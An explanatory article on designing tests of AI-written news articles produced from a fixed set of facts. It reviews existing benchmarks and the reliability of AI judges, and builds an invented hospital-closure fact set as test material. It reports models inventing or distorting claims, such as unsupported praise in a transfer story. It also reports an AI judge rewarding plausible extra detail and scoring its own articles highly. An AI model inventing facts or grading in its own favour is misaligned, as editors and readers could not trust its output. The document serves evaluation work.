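# Grading AI-written journalism: how to test articles built from a fixed set of facts

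## The task: writing an article from supplied facts

Newsrooms use large language models, which are AI systems that produce text, to transcribe interviews, translate stories and write summaries, and some now let them draft whole articles. Those drafts are hard to judge because two good journalists with the same notes will write different stories, and both may be fine. But if a tester gives the model a complete set of facts and nothing else, a checker can compare every sentence of the article with that set.

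The writer receives a fact set and an editor's brief and uses them to write a publishable article. The fact set contains all the material for the article in numbered entries, each with its source. The brief specifies the length, the readership and the kind of article. The writer may not search the web, phone anybody or add details from elsewhere.

Take an invented story about a county hospital. Part of its fact set might look like this:

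1. Ellery County Hospital will close its maternity ward on 1 March. (Hospital press release)
2. The ward delivered 412 babies last year. (Hospital press release)
3. Five years earlier it delivered 590. (Hospital annual report)
4. The next nearest maternity ward is in Corrin, 38 miles away. (County health department)
5. "We could not staff the ward safely at night." (Dana Whitlock, the hospital's chief executive, in an interview)
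6. Managers "may have known by the spring" that the ward would close. (A midwife who asked the reporter not to name her, in an interview)
7. The hospital opened in 1962. (Hospital annual report)

Suppose the brief asks for 600 words for the front page of the county's weekly paper. The writer has to decide whether to open with the closing date or the 38-mile drive, how much to rely on an anonymous, hedged remark, and whether to mention 1962.

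### Reporting and writing

The test covers only writing, which means choosing among the supplied facts, putting them in order and finding the words. It doesn't cover reporting, the work of finding and verifying those facts. In the hospital story, that work included obtaining the press release, digging out an old annual report and persuading a midwife to talk.

Newspapers separated reporting from writing long before AI. Business Report (2026) describes the old "rewrite desk", where journalists took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into prose. Gina Chua, who runs a journalism centre at the City University of New York, points out in *Which Hunt?* (2026) that many news stories are still the joint work of reporters, writers, bureau chiefs and copy editors. She asks how different it would be if machines did some of those jobs.

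The task would be somewhat different if the writer also did the reporting, because writers find the gaps in a story by writing it. Anyone drafting the hospital article will wonder what happens to a woman who goes into labour at two in the morning when snow has shut the road to Corrin. The answer isn't in the fact set. A journalist who did both jobs would ring the ambulance service, but the rules of the test forbid the call, so the test cannot measure whether a writer would think to make it. It can penalise a writer who fills the gap by inventing a plausible ambulance plan.

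### Terms

The rest of the subject needs a small vocabulary. The examples all come from the hospital story.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact set | The complete, numbered material the writer receives: facts, documents, quotations and their sources | Entries 1 to 7, and the rest of the list |
| Claim | The smallest statement in an article that someone can check by itself | "The ward, which delivered 412 babies last year, will close on 1 March" contains two |
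| Supported claim | A claim that is in the fact set outright or by direct implication | "The maternity ward will close on 1 March" |
| Permitted inference | A claim that follows from the fact set by arithmetic or ordinary common sense | "Births on the ward fell by 178 in five years" |
| Outside knowledge | A claim that is true in the world but absent from the fact set | "Many rural American hospitals have stopped delivering babies" |
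| Distortion | A claim that alters something in the fact set, such as a number, a quotation or its certainty | "Managers knew by the spring" |
| Invention | A claim with no basis in the fact set or in the world the fact set describes | "Expectant mothers wept in the lobby" |
| Completeness | How much of what a good article needed from the fact set it used, weighted by importance | Leaving out the 38 miles costs more than leaving out 1962 |
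| Importance tier | The rank a fact gets before grading: essential, valuable or background | The closing date is essential, the fall in births valuable, 1962 background |
| Real, renamed and invented fact sets | Material from actual events; the same material under new names and dates; material somebody made up from the start | An actual ward closure; that closure moved to a fictional town; Ellery County, which never existed |
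| Leakage | A model's use of what it learned in training in place of the supplied facts | For an actual closure, the model prints a birth total from old news coverage and ignores the supplied one |
| Claim checker | A person or model that decides whether the fact set supports one claim | A copy editor compares "590 babies" with entry 3 |
| AI judge | A language model that grades an article or compares two | A model reads two versions of the story and picks the better one |
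| Clean-article rate | The share of articles with no distortion or invention at all | 14 clean articles out of 20 make 70 per cent |

Inventions are easier to catch than distortions. The weeping mothers, for example, appear nowhere in the notes. "Managers knew by the spring" is based on a real entry, so a hurried editor who checks it against the notes will find the midwife, the managers and the spring all present, and may miss the distortion.

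### Fidelity and truth

An article is faithful if it agrees with its fact set and true if it agrees with the world. Faithfulness and truth usually go together, so it is easy to forget that an article can have one without the other.

Suppose a hospital clerk swapped two digits, so entry 2 lists 412 babies when the ward really delivered 421. An article that prints 412 is faithful to the supplied facts, even though the number is false. The test has to count 421 as a distortion, even though it is correct, because no document given to the writer contained it. Perhaps the model had seen the corrected figure in training (if this were an actual hospital), or perhaps it garbled the number and happened to get it right. An editor reading the draft cannot tell which of these happened, or distinguish either from a case where the altered number is wrong. A figure with a source is more useful to a newsroom,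 even when the source contains a mistake, because someone can correct the source.

Attribution narrows the gap. "The ward delivered 412 babies last year, according to the hospital" is true despite the clerk's error, because the hospital did give that figure. But attribution protects the newspaper more than the reader, who still comes away with the wrong number.

Some errors can be detected from the supplied material. If the fact set also included board minutes that gave the figure as 421, a careful writer would notice the conflict and either report both figures or avoid relying on one. The test should cover this because it is a writing skill. Errors that can't be detected from the material are the reporter's responsibility, so a model with a perfect score could still produce articles with many mistakes if the reporters supplied them.

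Journalists use "accuracy" to mean both truth and fidelity to the supplied facts. *Towards Ecologically Valid LLM Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop where 23 journalists tried to sketch a test of AI for their trade. The session on accuracy started from a definition about "seeking the truth", and participants soon asked whether accuracy was objective. One researcher taking notes concluded that accuracy would look different for different uses. For an article written from supplied facts, it has to mean fidelity, and that is the better word to use when publishing results.

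### Newsrooms in 2026

The Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption* describes a collection of newsroom uses of AI from 142 countries. Most of what newsrooms do with AI is quite different from the task here, and the useful way to sort the cases is by how much a person has chosen before the model starts writing.

Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional daily, does not let AI write its stories, but a model writes a short version of each finished one, which the reporter and then an editor check. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes the process. Trattner discloses that the newspaper and its owner help fund the research centre he directs. The newspaper's development editor guessed that one short version in ten needs a fix. He "almost never" sees hallucinations, which are details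 a model makes up. The common faults are clumsy grammar and a summary that misses what the reporter thinks is the main point. These are one editor's estimates, but they suggest that a model sometimes picks the wrong points even when a journalist has already put the important ones first. Choosing from raw notes is harder, so one would expect this fault to be more common there.

The American newspaper chain McClatchy also starts from finished articles. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that its "Content Scaling Agent" has mostly summarised staff articles, and that reporters in its unionised newsrooms demanded that the company keep their names off the results.

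The closest match to the test is the "AI rewrite desk" that Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer, two Ohio news outlets with the same editor, Chris Quinn, have shared since January 2026. Advance Local's job advertisement, *AI Rewrite Specialist*, asked for someone to use AI to turn reporters' notes and quotes into stories ready for publication. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the successful applicant, Joshua Newman, works with an in-house version of ChatGPT, and both he and the reporter check each draft. The Lamp's *The Electronic Rewrite Man*, a hostile essay, quotes a letter to readers in which Quinn describes the reporters' jobs as now "100 percent reporting".

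Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters produce as many stories as before and have gained an extra day for work in the field. One of them, Hannah Drown, spent hers in rural Lorain County, listening to farmers who feared losing their land to industry. Atassi also said that the AI does hallucinate, that it most often gets quotations wrong, and that no error has reached publication. Her account may be accurate, but it comes from the person running the experiment and doesn't include an error rate. With good checkers, a desk could publish no errors whether its model botched a quotation in every second draft or in one draft out of a hundred. In March, Business Report found that the desk was using AI mostly for brief, straightforward items from the suburbs, so its record is thin evidence about long features.

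Other publishers give AI more of the work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* reports that Daily News, a company launched in October 2026, turns transcripts of public meetings and government documents into articles for 45 local publications, 11 of which have no local editor. "AI-native" outlets, of which one database lists about 30, automate even more. At one of them, Italy's Redazione Zero, software agents choose, write and check the stories, and Kahn (2026) found in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* that the publisher approves none of them before publication. A writing test examines only one part of such a system, so an outlet could pass it easily and still choose the wrong stories or trust the wrong sources.

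Some newsrooms refuse to publish AI-written articles. The science magazine Quanta states in its *AI Editorial Policy*, updated in March 2026, "We do not publish stories drafted or edited using AI tools." Abridged, a local newsroom in California, announced a similar rule for its writing in November in *A human being wrote this*, a notice by its editor (Lillis, 2026). A good test result might not change either newsroom's policy. Quanta worries about accuracy, which a test can address, but also about its credibility and its relationship with readers, which depend on more than accuracy.

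### What a fair test needs

In October 2026 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), which convenes a working group of 23 people from journalism, research and technology, reviewed the research on how news organisations evaluate AI tools. *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026) found that "little attention" had gone to evaluation methods, despite a broad literature on the uses of AI in journalism. The group therefore began with studies from other fields and looked for practices journalism could borrow. CNTI's director, Amy Mitchell, adds in a note that no one set of measures fits every use, and that a newsroom should settle what it wants from a tool before deciding how to evaluate it. The tests that AI companies run rarely measure what matters in a newsroom, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools*.

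Mitchell's advice is easier to follow for a single task than for "AI in journalism" as a whole. For this task, the requirements follow fairly directly from the ways a test could go wrong.

The grader must know every fact the writer had. A working reporter's notes are a poor basis for the test because they leave out much of what the reporter knows. If an article includes a detail that isn't in the notes, the grader can't tell whether the writer invented it or heard it from the reporter. So the fact set has to be complete and written down before anyone starts the article.

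The model should get no help from memory. If the hospital closure happened and the model's training data included the coverage, a good article may reflect the original journalists' work more than the model's ability. Some of the journalists whom Li and colleagues observed wanted private material for this reason, while others worried that outsiders could not then inspect the test. Both concerns are reasonable, and they remain in conflict.

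Graders must be able to check each claim separately. If they just read two drafts and pick the one that feels better, they are likely to favor fluent prose even when it contains a wrong number. Florent Daudens of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* that such "vibe checks" capture only a preference for one style over another.

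If the test had only these features, a two-sentence article giving the closing date and the name of the hospital would win, because every claim in it is sound, even though the article is useless. The score therefore also needs to credit selection, meaning that the article used the facts the story required and left the clutter out. A model could still get full marks by copying the essential entries in numerical order, which would produce an article no editor would print. So the score needs to credit the writing as well. The writing should be judged against the brief, since the workshop's participants noted that a narrative story needs tension and a fact-based one needs accurate representation.

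The last step is to have some journalists write from the same fact set, to the same brief, and put their articles through the same checking. People also misquote and misread their notes, so if 8 per cent of a model's claims are distortions, an editor needs this comparison to tell whether that rate is unusually high. When a person's work is the standard, one question from the workshop applies to the checkers as much as to the writers: "how do you know if the people are accurate"?

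## What existing tests of AI news writing measure

None of the closest existing tests of AI news writing has all of these features. Some cover smaller tasks than writing an article, such as writing headlines and summaries. Others require a whole article, but they take the material from a journalist's finished story or don't check the article's claims against the material.

### Headlines, summaries and other small jobs

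*Domain-Specific Evaluation Strategies for AI in Journalism* (2024) called for test frameworks specific to journalism. Li, Chen and colleagues published one for Chinese, *NewsBench*, the same year (Forum AI's NewsBench of 2026 is a different test). Ten journalism students wrote its 1,267 test items from published articles, and a senior journalist reviewed their drafts. The model writes a short answer for 817 items and picks one of four options for the other 450. The items cover five editing jobs: writing a headline, summarising, continuing a text, expanding a text and refining its style.

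GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, graded the short answers. For writing, it scored fluency, coherence, journalistic style and how well the answer followed instructions. For safety, it assessed each item on one of six criteria: civil language, bias, privacy, social harm, journalistic ethics or illegal activity.

The writing scores could range from 0.75 to 2.5, but all eleven models scored between 2.18 and 2.44, so the scores do little to distinguish them. The same models did much worse on the multiple-choice writing questions, where the best, ERNIE Bot, got 53 per cent right and GPT-4 got 46 per cent. It seems more likely that GPT-4 was a generous grader than that recognising good journalism is harder than writing it. Li, Chen and colleagues report high correlations between GPT-4's grades and people's, but adding half a point to every grade would not change those correlations.

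Two of the five jobs, continuing and expanding, are nearly the opposite of writing from fixed facts, because the model has to add text to what a journalist wrote. Accuracy counts toward the writing score only as one part of style, so a model that expanded the Ellery County press release with a well-written paragraph about anxious parents could score very well.

A more recent Swedish test, BonEval, also doesn't require the model to write a whole article. *Reading the News* (2026) lists its six tasks: headlines, opening paragraphs, bullet-point summaries, topic labels, picking out the people and places central to a story, and a general-knowledge quiz. Writing the opening paragraph from the rest of the article is closest to the fixed-fact task, since the model has to decide what matters most. But news stories put their important facts near the top, so the second paragraph is a strong hint about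 the first.

### Rebuilding a published story

NewsAgent is the largest of the tests that end with a whole article. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows*, collected 31,097 stories that the BBC and the Associated Press (AP) published between 1 June and 14 July 2025, and kept 6,237. They split each story into sentences, picture captions and quotations. GPT-4 labelled each piece as firsthand, meaning a reporter would have had it on the day, or historical, meaning background and earlier events. Two people checked the labels, and the team dropped any piece on which there was no agreement. About 69 per cent of the pieces were firsthand.

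The model starts with the headline, the date and all the firsthand pieces. It must search an archive of historical pieces for the background, and a filter hides anything that appeared on or after the story's date. It can insert a piece it has found, remove one or stop, with a limit of 20 actions. A final step rewrites the collected pieces as an article.

Chien and colleagues score the model's searching and editing by comparing its choices with the published story. Precision is the share of the model's picks that the journalist also used. Recall is the share of the journalist's material that the model picked. F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both are high. In the "one-step" setting, the model chooses its action and the content together, while in the "two-step" setting it chooses the kind of action first.

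| Model | Search F1, one step | Search F1, two steps | Edit F1, one step | Edit F1, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.233 | 0.150 | 0.267 | 0.147 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.237 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.206 | 0.142 | 0.214 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-32B | could not do it | 0.120 | could not do it | 0.121 |
| Llama 4 Scout | could not do it | 0.126 | could not do it | 0.126 |
| Simple rule: insert the top five search results | 0.058 | not run | 0.058 | not run |

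Most of the low editing scores come from models making too few edits. In the one-step setting, 81 per cent of what GPT-4o kept matched the journalist's choices, but it kept only 21 per cent of the matching material it was given. It inserted an average of 1.3 pieces per article, and no model ever removed a piece.

These scores look very poor, but they're hard to judge because no second journalist did the same search. If one newspaper's story about Ellery County used the fall in births and another's used the 38-mile drive, each would score badly against the other. Chien and colleagues make much the same point, and say that a higher F1 isn't necessarily better. An earlier study of press releases also found that models and journalists chose different facts and angles.

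The source of the material is a bigger concern for anyone who wants to borrow the design. The BBC or the AP published every firsthand piece, so a journalist had already cut the dull quotations, duplicate figures and irrelevant facts. Only the archive contains anything to reject. If someone made a NewsAgent task from a finished story about the hospital, the journalist would probably have cut the 1962 opening date, and a headline like "Mothers face 38-mile drive as ward closes" would show the model what to lead with. The pieces are also in the journalist's own words, so the model starts from professional prose.

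### The judge and the Liverpool transfer

GPT-4 grades the finished articles by comparing two versions of a story on factual consistency, logical consistency, importance, readability, objectivity and journalistic style, and then naming an overall winner. The human-written articles did not have the highest win rates. They were shorter and often tied on facts and objectivity. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did especially well, mainly on style and importance. Chien and colleagues link this to the extra background in its articles.

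This result depends on how reliable the judge is, so it does not by itself show that AI writes better than journalists, though that may be true of some short news items. The team took 100 human-written articles, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each write their own version, and showed two people every pairing of the three versions, 300 pairs in all. When GPT-4 gave a single overall verdict, it agreed with the people on 53 per cent of the pairs where they clearly preferred one version, barely better than chance. When it judged each of the six qualities before naming a winner, agreement rose to 72 per cent. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 59 to 69 per cent.

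Going through the qualities one by one clearly helps. Still, 72 per cent is well short of the agreement between the two people, who agreed on a winner in 283 of the 300 pairs, or 94 per cent.

If a judge like this is equally likely to be wrong whichever article people prefer, and people prefer the human article in a share *p* of cases, the judge will pick the human article in 0.72*p* + 0.28(1 − *p*) of cases. A true preference of 80 per cent comes out as 63 per cent. Mistakes of this kind shrink a lead but can't reverse it, so the judge can put the worse articles ahead overall only if its mistakes favour one side.

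There is some reason to think they do. The judge, GPT-4, is given only the two articles, so it can't compare them with the material. It can't check most of the news from memory either, because it came out in 2023 and the stories are from the summer of 2025. Its "factual consistency" score must therefore measure something like how plausible an article sounds. Confident extra detail doesn't lower that score and may raise the one for importance. The check against human opinion used only articles by people and by the two GPT-4o models, so it doesn't show how well the judge handles Qwen's.

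One published pair of articles shows what the extra material can look like. In the summer of 2025 Liverpool signed the Scotland midfielder Kirsty Maclean from Rangers. The BBC's brief story gives her age, appearances, trophies, 10 caps and a few quotations. Qwen's version keeps the quotations, changes the 10 caps to "multiple caps" and adds commentary. It says the transfer "underscores her growing reputation as a talent capable of thriving in high-pressure environments". It also says her "technical flair" is "expected to bolster" the midfield, but not who expects this.

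The BBC's story doesn't mention flair or high pressure, so a fixed-fact test would count these claims as inventions unless another story in the archive mentioned them. The system repeats the rewrite if it finds no matching evidence for the text. But it looks for similar meaning, so unsupported praise of Maclean could pass because it resembles many other sentences about Maclean. Chien and colleagues describe the added context as a strength that improves the story's continuity, though a sports editor would probably cut most of it.

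All five models date from July 2024 to April 2025. Using models this old sensibly kept the news events out of their training data, but it also makes the win rates very weak evidence about the models newsrooms use at the end of 2026. The weaknesses in the design would also affect tests of newer models.

### Writing from supplied evidence

Professional judges rated human articles clearly better in a test of a similar kind of writing. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) presents QRAFT, a system that writes fact-checking articles, which explain to the public why a claim is true, false or somewhere in between. Its input is the claim, the verdict and the web pages a fact-checker consulted. One AI agent, a model given a particular job, extracts the relevant points and plans an outline. A second writes the draft, and a third acts as editor, generating up to ten questions about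 the draft before listing changes.

This is closer to the fixed-fact task than NewsAgent is, because the writer gets the evidence as whole documents, including irrelevant material. The verdict makes the writing easier, though, because the writer knows from it what the article has to argue.

The researchers ran QRAFT on 1,227 past claims and scored the results automatically. One of the measures, FactScore, breaks an article into small claims and calculates the share that a reference text supports. QRAFT got 0.83, against 0.74 for a plain prompt to GPT-4o mini. The reference text was the expert's article, not the evidence, so a correct detail that the expert had left out would count as unsupported, just like a fabrication. The score therefore doesn't show that 17 per cent of QRAFT's claims were invented. A fixed-fact test has to separate choosing different facts from making facts up, and this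 score combines them.

For a smaller trial, the researchers collected 12 claims about climate change, and professional fact-checkers rated four articles on each without knowing who or what had written them. The experts' articles scored 4.83 on a five-point scale of publishability, compared with 3.25 for QRAFT's and 3.16 for the plain prompt's. Twelve claims are far too few to separate QRAFT from the plain prompt, but the experts' lead over both is much larger.

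The raters' comments are more useful than the scores. The raters found the AI articles too elaborate, with details that didn't help explain the verdict, and repetitive where several sources overlapped. QRAFT cited more than 90 per cent of the sources it received, whereas an expert would combine five similar sources into one sentence. It also included facts without explaining their relevance. One article gave the carbon dioxide emissions from burning fossil fuels but didn't connect them to the point in dispute, which was whether the extra carbon dioxide in the air comes from people or nature.

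An AI judge had earlier scored the articles on the 1,227 past claims, and it seems to have rewarded elaboration. For relevance, it gave 4.65 to Storm, a rival system that writes long, detailed articles, and 4.31 to the plain prompt. The fact-checkers reversed that order, giving Storm 3.75 and the plain prompt 4.41, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the claims were different.

QRAFT outscored the experts on one quality, explaining why the claim was worth checking, by 3.75 to 3.25. Some fact-checking organisations require that explanation and others don't, so the experts lost marks for following their own organisations' rules. An editor's brief would have settled beforehand whether to include it.

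*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a checklist and builds each task around it, arguing that extracting a checklist from existing documents is error-prone. For its news-writing task, GPT-4o made up a topic and a list of factual statements, many of which break an AP stylebook rule, for example by spelling out "eleven" where AP style uses "11". The model being tested must write an article of a set length that includes every statement, with the style corrected. The score combines the share of statements the article includes with how closely it follows AP style.

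A fixed-fact test should also start from the facts. But because this test requires every statement, the writer never has to choose which ones to include, and neither part of the score penalizes invented facts. The length target makes this worse because it encourages a model to pad the article once it has used all the facts.

Xiao and colleagues also graded one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with six different AI judges. Its news-writing score was about 10 with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, 20 with Qwen2.5-72B and 29 with GPT-4o. On a companion task, where the judge only had to check whether each fact appeared in a biography, all six judges scored it between 58 and 61. Since the judges could agree on whether a fact was there, their disagreement over the news articles probably came from the style half of the score. Qwen2.5-72B, the regular judge, gave its own news articles 31.8, ahead of those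 by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. That could be a coincidence, but it's a good reason not to have a model grade its own articles.

### What journalists wanted from a shared test

The tests so far mostly started with researchers. The workshop that Li and colleagues at Northwestern University observed started with journalists. It took place in May 2025, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Benchmarking AI Tools for Newsrooms*, the page for a later talk about it. Small groups tried to design tests for six uses of AI:

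- extracting information from documents
- searching material by meaning, such as looking through transcripts for a concept
- summarising
- turning a story into another form, such as a quiz
- background research
- fact-checking

The six do not include writing an article from a reporter's notes. The organisers chose them partly from earlier research and partly from a survey of the participants, so the omission may just reflect what newsrooms were doing with AI at the time, eight months before Cleveland's rewrite desk opened.

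The groups had trouble agreeing on a shared test even for these uses. A summary for a reporter who will read the whole document needs different qualities from a summary at the top of a published story, and participants kept finding that a small change in the task would make a test useless to them. Newsrooms also hold confidential material that they can't share. Experienced journalists have to produce the correct answers, and their time is newsrooms' scarcest resource. Small local newsrooms can spare the least effort for testing, even though they might gain the most from AI help.

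Some participants wanted one industry-wide test anyway, partly to put pressure on AI companies. Many preferred what they called a "cookbook", a set of instructions that each newsroom could adapt. Li and colleagues sided mostly with the cookbook. They recommend turning journalistic values into measures that fit the task, stating the context a test covers, making it easy for journalists to apply their own judgement, and building the test in parts that a newsroom can replace. For the hospital story, this would mean stating that the test covers a 600-word news article for local readers, and letting another newsroom swap in its own ranking of the facts.

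They then built a sample cookbook for extracting information, using data from three published investigations. When they showed part of it to journalists in an online session, one attendee objected that the process "happens after hypotheses have been clearly defined". The reporters on those investigations had already chosen the question, and the model only had to find the answer in the documents. NewsAgent has the same weakness. Building a test from finished journalism is easy because journalists have already made the hard choices, so the test can't measure whether a model would make them well.

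A high score for summaries shouldn't reassure an editor about articles, because a model's results can differ widely even between similar tasks. Columbia Journalism Review found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was slightly better than before at working out when, where and by whom a photograph was taken. The investigative group Bellingcat found it markedly worse than an older OpenAI model at working out a photograph's location.

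### What is missing for the fixed-fact task

The table compares the four most relevant tests with what a fixed-fact test needs.

| Test | Does the material include facts to leave out? | Does anyone check every claim against the material? | How does it grade the choice of facts? | Is there human work to compare with? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsAgent | Only in the archive | No, apart from a similarity check during rewriting | By overlap with one published story | Yes, the published story |
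| QRAFT's trials | Yes | No, the check uses the expert's article | Indirectly, through experts' ratings | Yes, the expert's article |
| LongWeave's news task | No | No, it looks only for the required facts | It doesn't, since all are compulsory | No |
| Chinese NewsBench | Varies with the job | No | Not separately | Sample answers exist, but the scoring ignores them |

The gap in the third column is the most serious, because an accusation that the evidence doesn't support could pass all four tests. Suppose a model writes "Managers knew by the spring" about the Ellery County ward, when the midwife had said only that they "may have known". NewsAgent's judge would not be given the midwife's statement. LongWeave's judge might well mark the fact as covered. QRAFT's FactScore would depend on what the expert's article said about the managers, and the Chinese NewsBench would rate the sentence as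 fluent and in good news style.

These tests also give only limited evidence of how well a writer chooses facts. NewsAgent compares the model's choices with those of one journalist on one day, and the fact-checkers' ratings cover selection only as part of a general impression. Nobody in these tests ranked the available facts before seeing any articles, so a grader can't distinguish a writer who missed the 38-mile drive from one who sensibly left out 1962.

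The human articles in NewsAgent and QRAFT's trials are a weaker comparison than they look, because their writers had done their own reporting or research and knew things the model wasn't given.

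## Writing the fact set and the brief

People have taken tests like this for decades. In most American states, would-be lawyers sit the Multistate Performance Test (MPT), which gives them a bundle of papers about a client and 90 minutes to write a document such as a memo or letter. The University Interscholastic League (UIL), which runs school contests in Texas, has students write news and feature stories from a fact sheet. In Britain, reporters trying for the senior qualification of the National Council for the Training of Journalists (NCTJ) cover a made-up emergency as it develops. According to NCTJ (2025), 280 candidates sat its exams in 2024-25. These exams are better models for a fact set than the AI tests, because the examiners start with facts that nobody has already turned into an article.

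### From story type to finished set

The setter, who writes the fact set, starts by choosing a type of story, because that determines which facts to include. A court report needs a charge and a plea, while a story about a closure needs a date, a reason, the people who decided and the people who will lose something.

The setter then lists the facts, one per entry, each with a source that the writer could name in print. The source should be as specific as "Hospital press release, 12 January" rather than just "hospital". An entry that combines two facts is hard to grade, because an article may use only one of them. The setter also has to fix the article's publication date. Students working from UIL's *News Writing* (2025), a contest sheet about a faked video of a school principal, know that their paper comes out on 27 March, four days before a public meeting about online safety. The meeting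 therefore belongs in the first sentence, which it wouldn't if the paper came out a week later, after the meeting had taken place.

Quotations need a label saying that the wording is exact. The UIL contest lets students quote people directly or indirectly as long as they keep the meaning, and its own model story shows how loose that rule is. Inside quotation marks, the superintendent's "these types of posts" becomes "these posts" and his "actions online" becomes "actions", while the principal's "these types of actions" becomes "these actions". These cuts keep the meaning, but checkers would disagree about whether to count them as three distortions, so a test needs a stricter rule. The writer may quote part of a sentence, but the words inside the quotation marks must match the entry.

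The setter then gives each fact an importance tier before anybody has written an article, and doesn't show the tiers to the writer. If the setter ranked the facts after reading the articles, the articles would influence the ranking. An editor who has just enjoyed an opening about the 38-mile drive will easily believe that the drive was essential all along. Bar examiners work in much the same way. Alexander Scherr, a long-serving MPT drafter, explains in *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams?* (Kurtz and Scherr, 2020) that the drafter writes a sheet of grading points along with the first draft of the test.

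It also helps to sketch an acceptable article at this stage. Kurtz, who chaired the committee for a companion essay exam, says his committee drafts a model analysis for every question, and that if the question and the analysis don't match, one of them has to change. If the setter's sketch needs a fact that isn't in the set, other articles will need it too.

Then a second editor checks the set for gaps and contradictions. UIL's *Feature Writing* (2024), a sheet about a stray cat in an art room, contains a few contradictions. In the summary at the top, three cups of brushes fall on the floor and the cat hides under a bookcase. In the teacher's interview, the cups fall on the counter and the cat is under a cabinet. The model story has the cups on the floor and the cat under a cabinet. A grader can't fairly mark any of these versions wrong. The editor also checks that the numbers are plausible.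 If Ellery County had 20,000 residents, 410 births a year would give it nearly twice the American birth rate, and a careful writer might start looking for an explanation.

The MPT is checked much more thoroughly. A committee reviews each paper line by line, outside experts read it, and eight to ten new lawyers try it under exam conditions. Scherr says the whole process takes about two years. A newsroom can't spend two years checking a fact set about a hospital ward, but two colleagues who each wrote the article from the set would probably find most of the faults in an afternoon.

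### A reporter's file

The material should look like what a reporter brings back: remarks as people made them, figures from a register, a line from meeting minutes, a note that someone hasn't returned a call. An MPT file can contain interview transcripts, letters, contracts, police reports and a lawyer's own notes. NewsAgent's pieces, by contrast, read like news copy, such as this one from Chien and colleagues: "Gray's report criticized leadership at No.10."

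Whole documents are more realistic but take more work, because they contain many small facts that the setter never thought about. The writer may use any of these, so the setter has to number them too. A list of plain statements is quicker to write and easier to check, but it means the setter has already done some of the writer's reading. The list is good enough for a first test, provided that its entries are notes and not news copy.

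The set should also contain more facts than the article can use. *Good news* (Boehringer, 2024), a guide for students entering the UIL news contest, warns them not to make up anything that isn't in the prompt and not to try to use all of it. A writer with too few facts to fill the article has to repeat or invent some, while one with more than enough has to choose which to include.

### The Ellery County set

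The full set keeps the seven entries quoted earlier, except that the hospital's count of births changes from 412 to 410. The writer sees everything but the last column. Exam setters invent places too, such as Franklin, the state where the MPT is set, and Oxdown, the town used in decades of past papers, according to NCTJ's *NQJ Examiners report* (2022).

| No. | Fact | Source | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
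| 1 | Ellery County Hospital will close its maternity ward on 1 March | Hospital press release, 12 January | Essential |
| 2 | The ward delivered 410 babies last year | Hospital press release, 12 January | Valuable |
| 3 | Five years earlier it delivered 590 | Hospital annual report | Valuable |
| 4 | The next nearest maternity ward is in Corrin, 38 miles away | County health department | Essential |
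| 5 | The hospital could not staff the ward safely at night (Q1) | Dana Whitlock, chief executive, interview, 13 January | Essential |
| 6 | Managers may have known by last spring that the ward would close (Q2) | A nurse-midwife at the hospital, who asked the reporter not to name her, interview, 14 January | Valuable |
| 7 | The hospital opened in 1962 | Hospital annual report | Background |
| 8 | The state recorded 462 births at the hospital last year | State birth register | Valuable |
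| 9 | The hospital's board voted 5 to 2 on 8 January to close the ward | Board minutes | Essential |
| 10 | The hospital in Corrin will take the 97 women due to give birth at Ellery after the closure | Hospital press release, 12 January | Essential |
| 11 | The board will hold a public meeting at Ellery High School at 7 p.m. on 29 January | Board notice | Essential |
| 12 | The ward needs nine night nurses and has five | Board papers | Valuable |
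| 13 | The ward lost $1.9 million last year | Board papers | Valuable |
| 14 | A memo in August told staff that the ward would stay open | Staff memo, 20 August | Valuable |
| 15 | Whitlock would not say when managers first knew of the closure, and referred the reporter to the board chair | Phone call, 15 January | Valuable |
| 16 | The chair, Paul Renner, has not answered an email and two phone calls about the nurse's allegation | Reporter's log, 15 to 21 January | Valuable |
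| 17 | Tessa Marlow, of Ellery, is due to give birth on 9 March (Q3) | Marlow, interview, 19 January | Valuable |
| 18 | In 1987 a nurse delivered twins in the hospital elevator during a power cut, and the parents named one Otis | Hospital newsletter | Background |
| 19 | The hospital has 64 beds | Hospital annual report | Background |
| 20 | The county has 41,200 residents | County health department | Background |
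| 21 | Whitlock became chief executive two years ago | Hospital website | Background |
| 22 | The board meets in the hospital cafeteria | Board minutes | Background |
| 23 | Schoolchildren painted the mural of geese in the ward's corridor | Reporter's notes, 14 January | Background |
| 24 | At 9.40 p.m. on 14 January, two of the ward's six rooms had patients | Reporter's notes, 14 January | Background |

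The wording of the three quotations is exact:

- Q1, Whitlock: "We could not staff the ward safely at night."
- Q2, the nurse: "They may have known by the spring. I can't prove it."
- Q3, Marlow: "I timed the drive on Sunday. Fifty minutes, and that was without snow."

The six essential facts are the ones a pregnant reader in the county would be angry to have missed. The money, the fall in births and the nurse's allegation improve the story, but the paper could run it without any one of them. The tiers would be different for other readers. A national newspaper, for example, would not need to mention the meeting at the high school.

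Fact 15 is the kind of entry a second editor adds. Without it, the file includes an interview with the chief executive and an allegation against her managers, but doesn't show that anyone asked her about the allegation.

### Five planted difficulties

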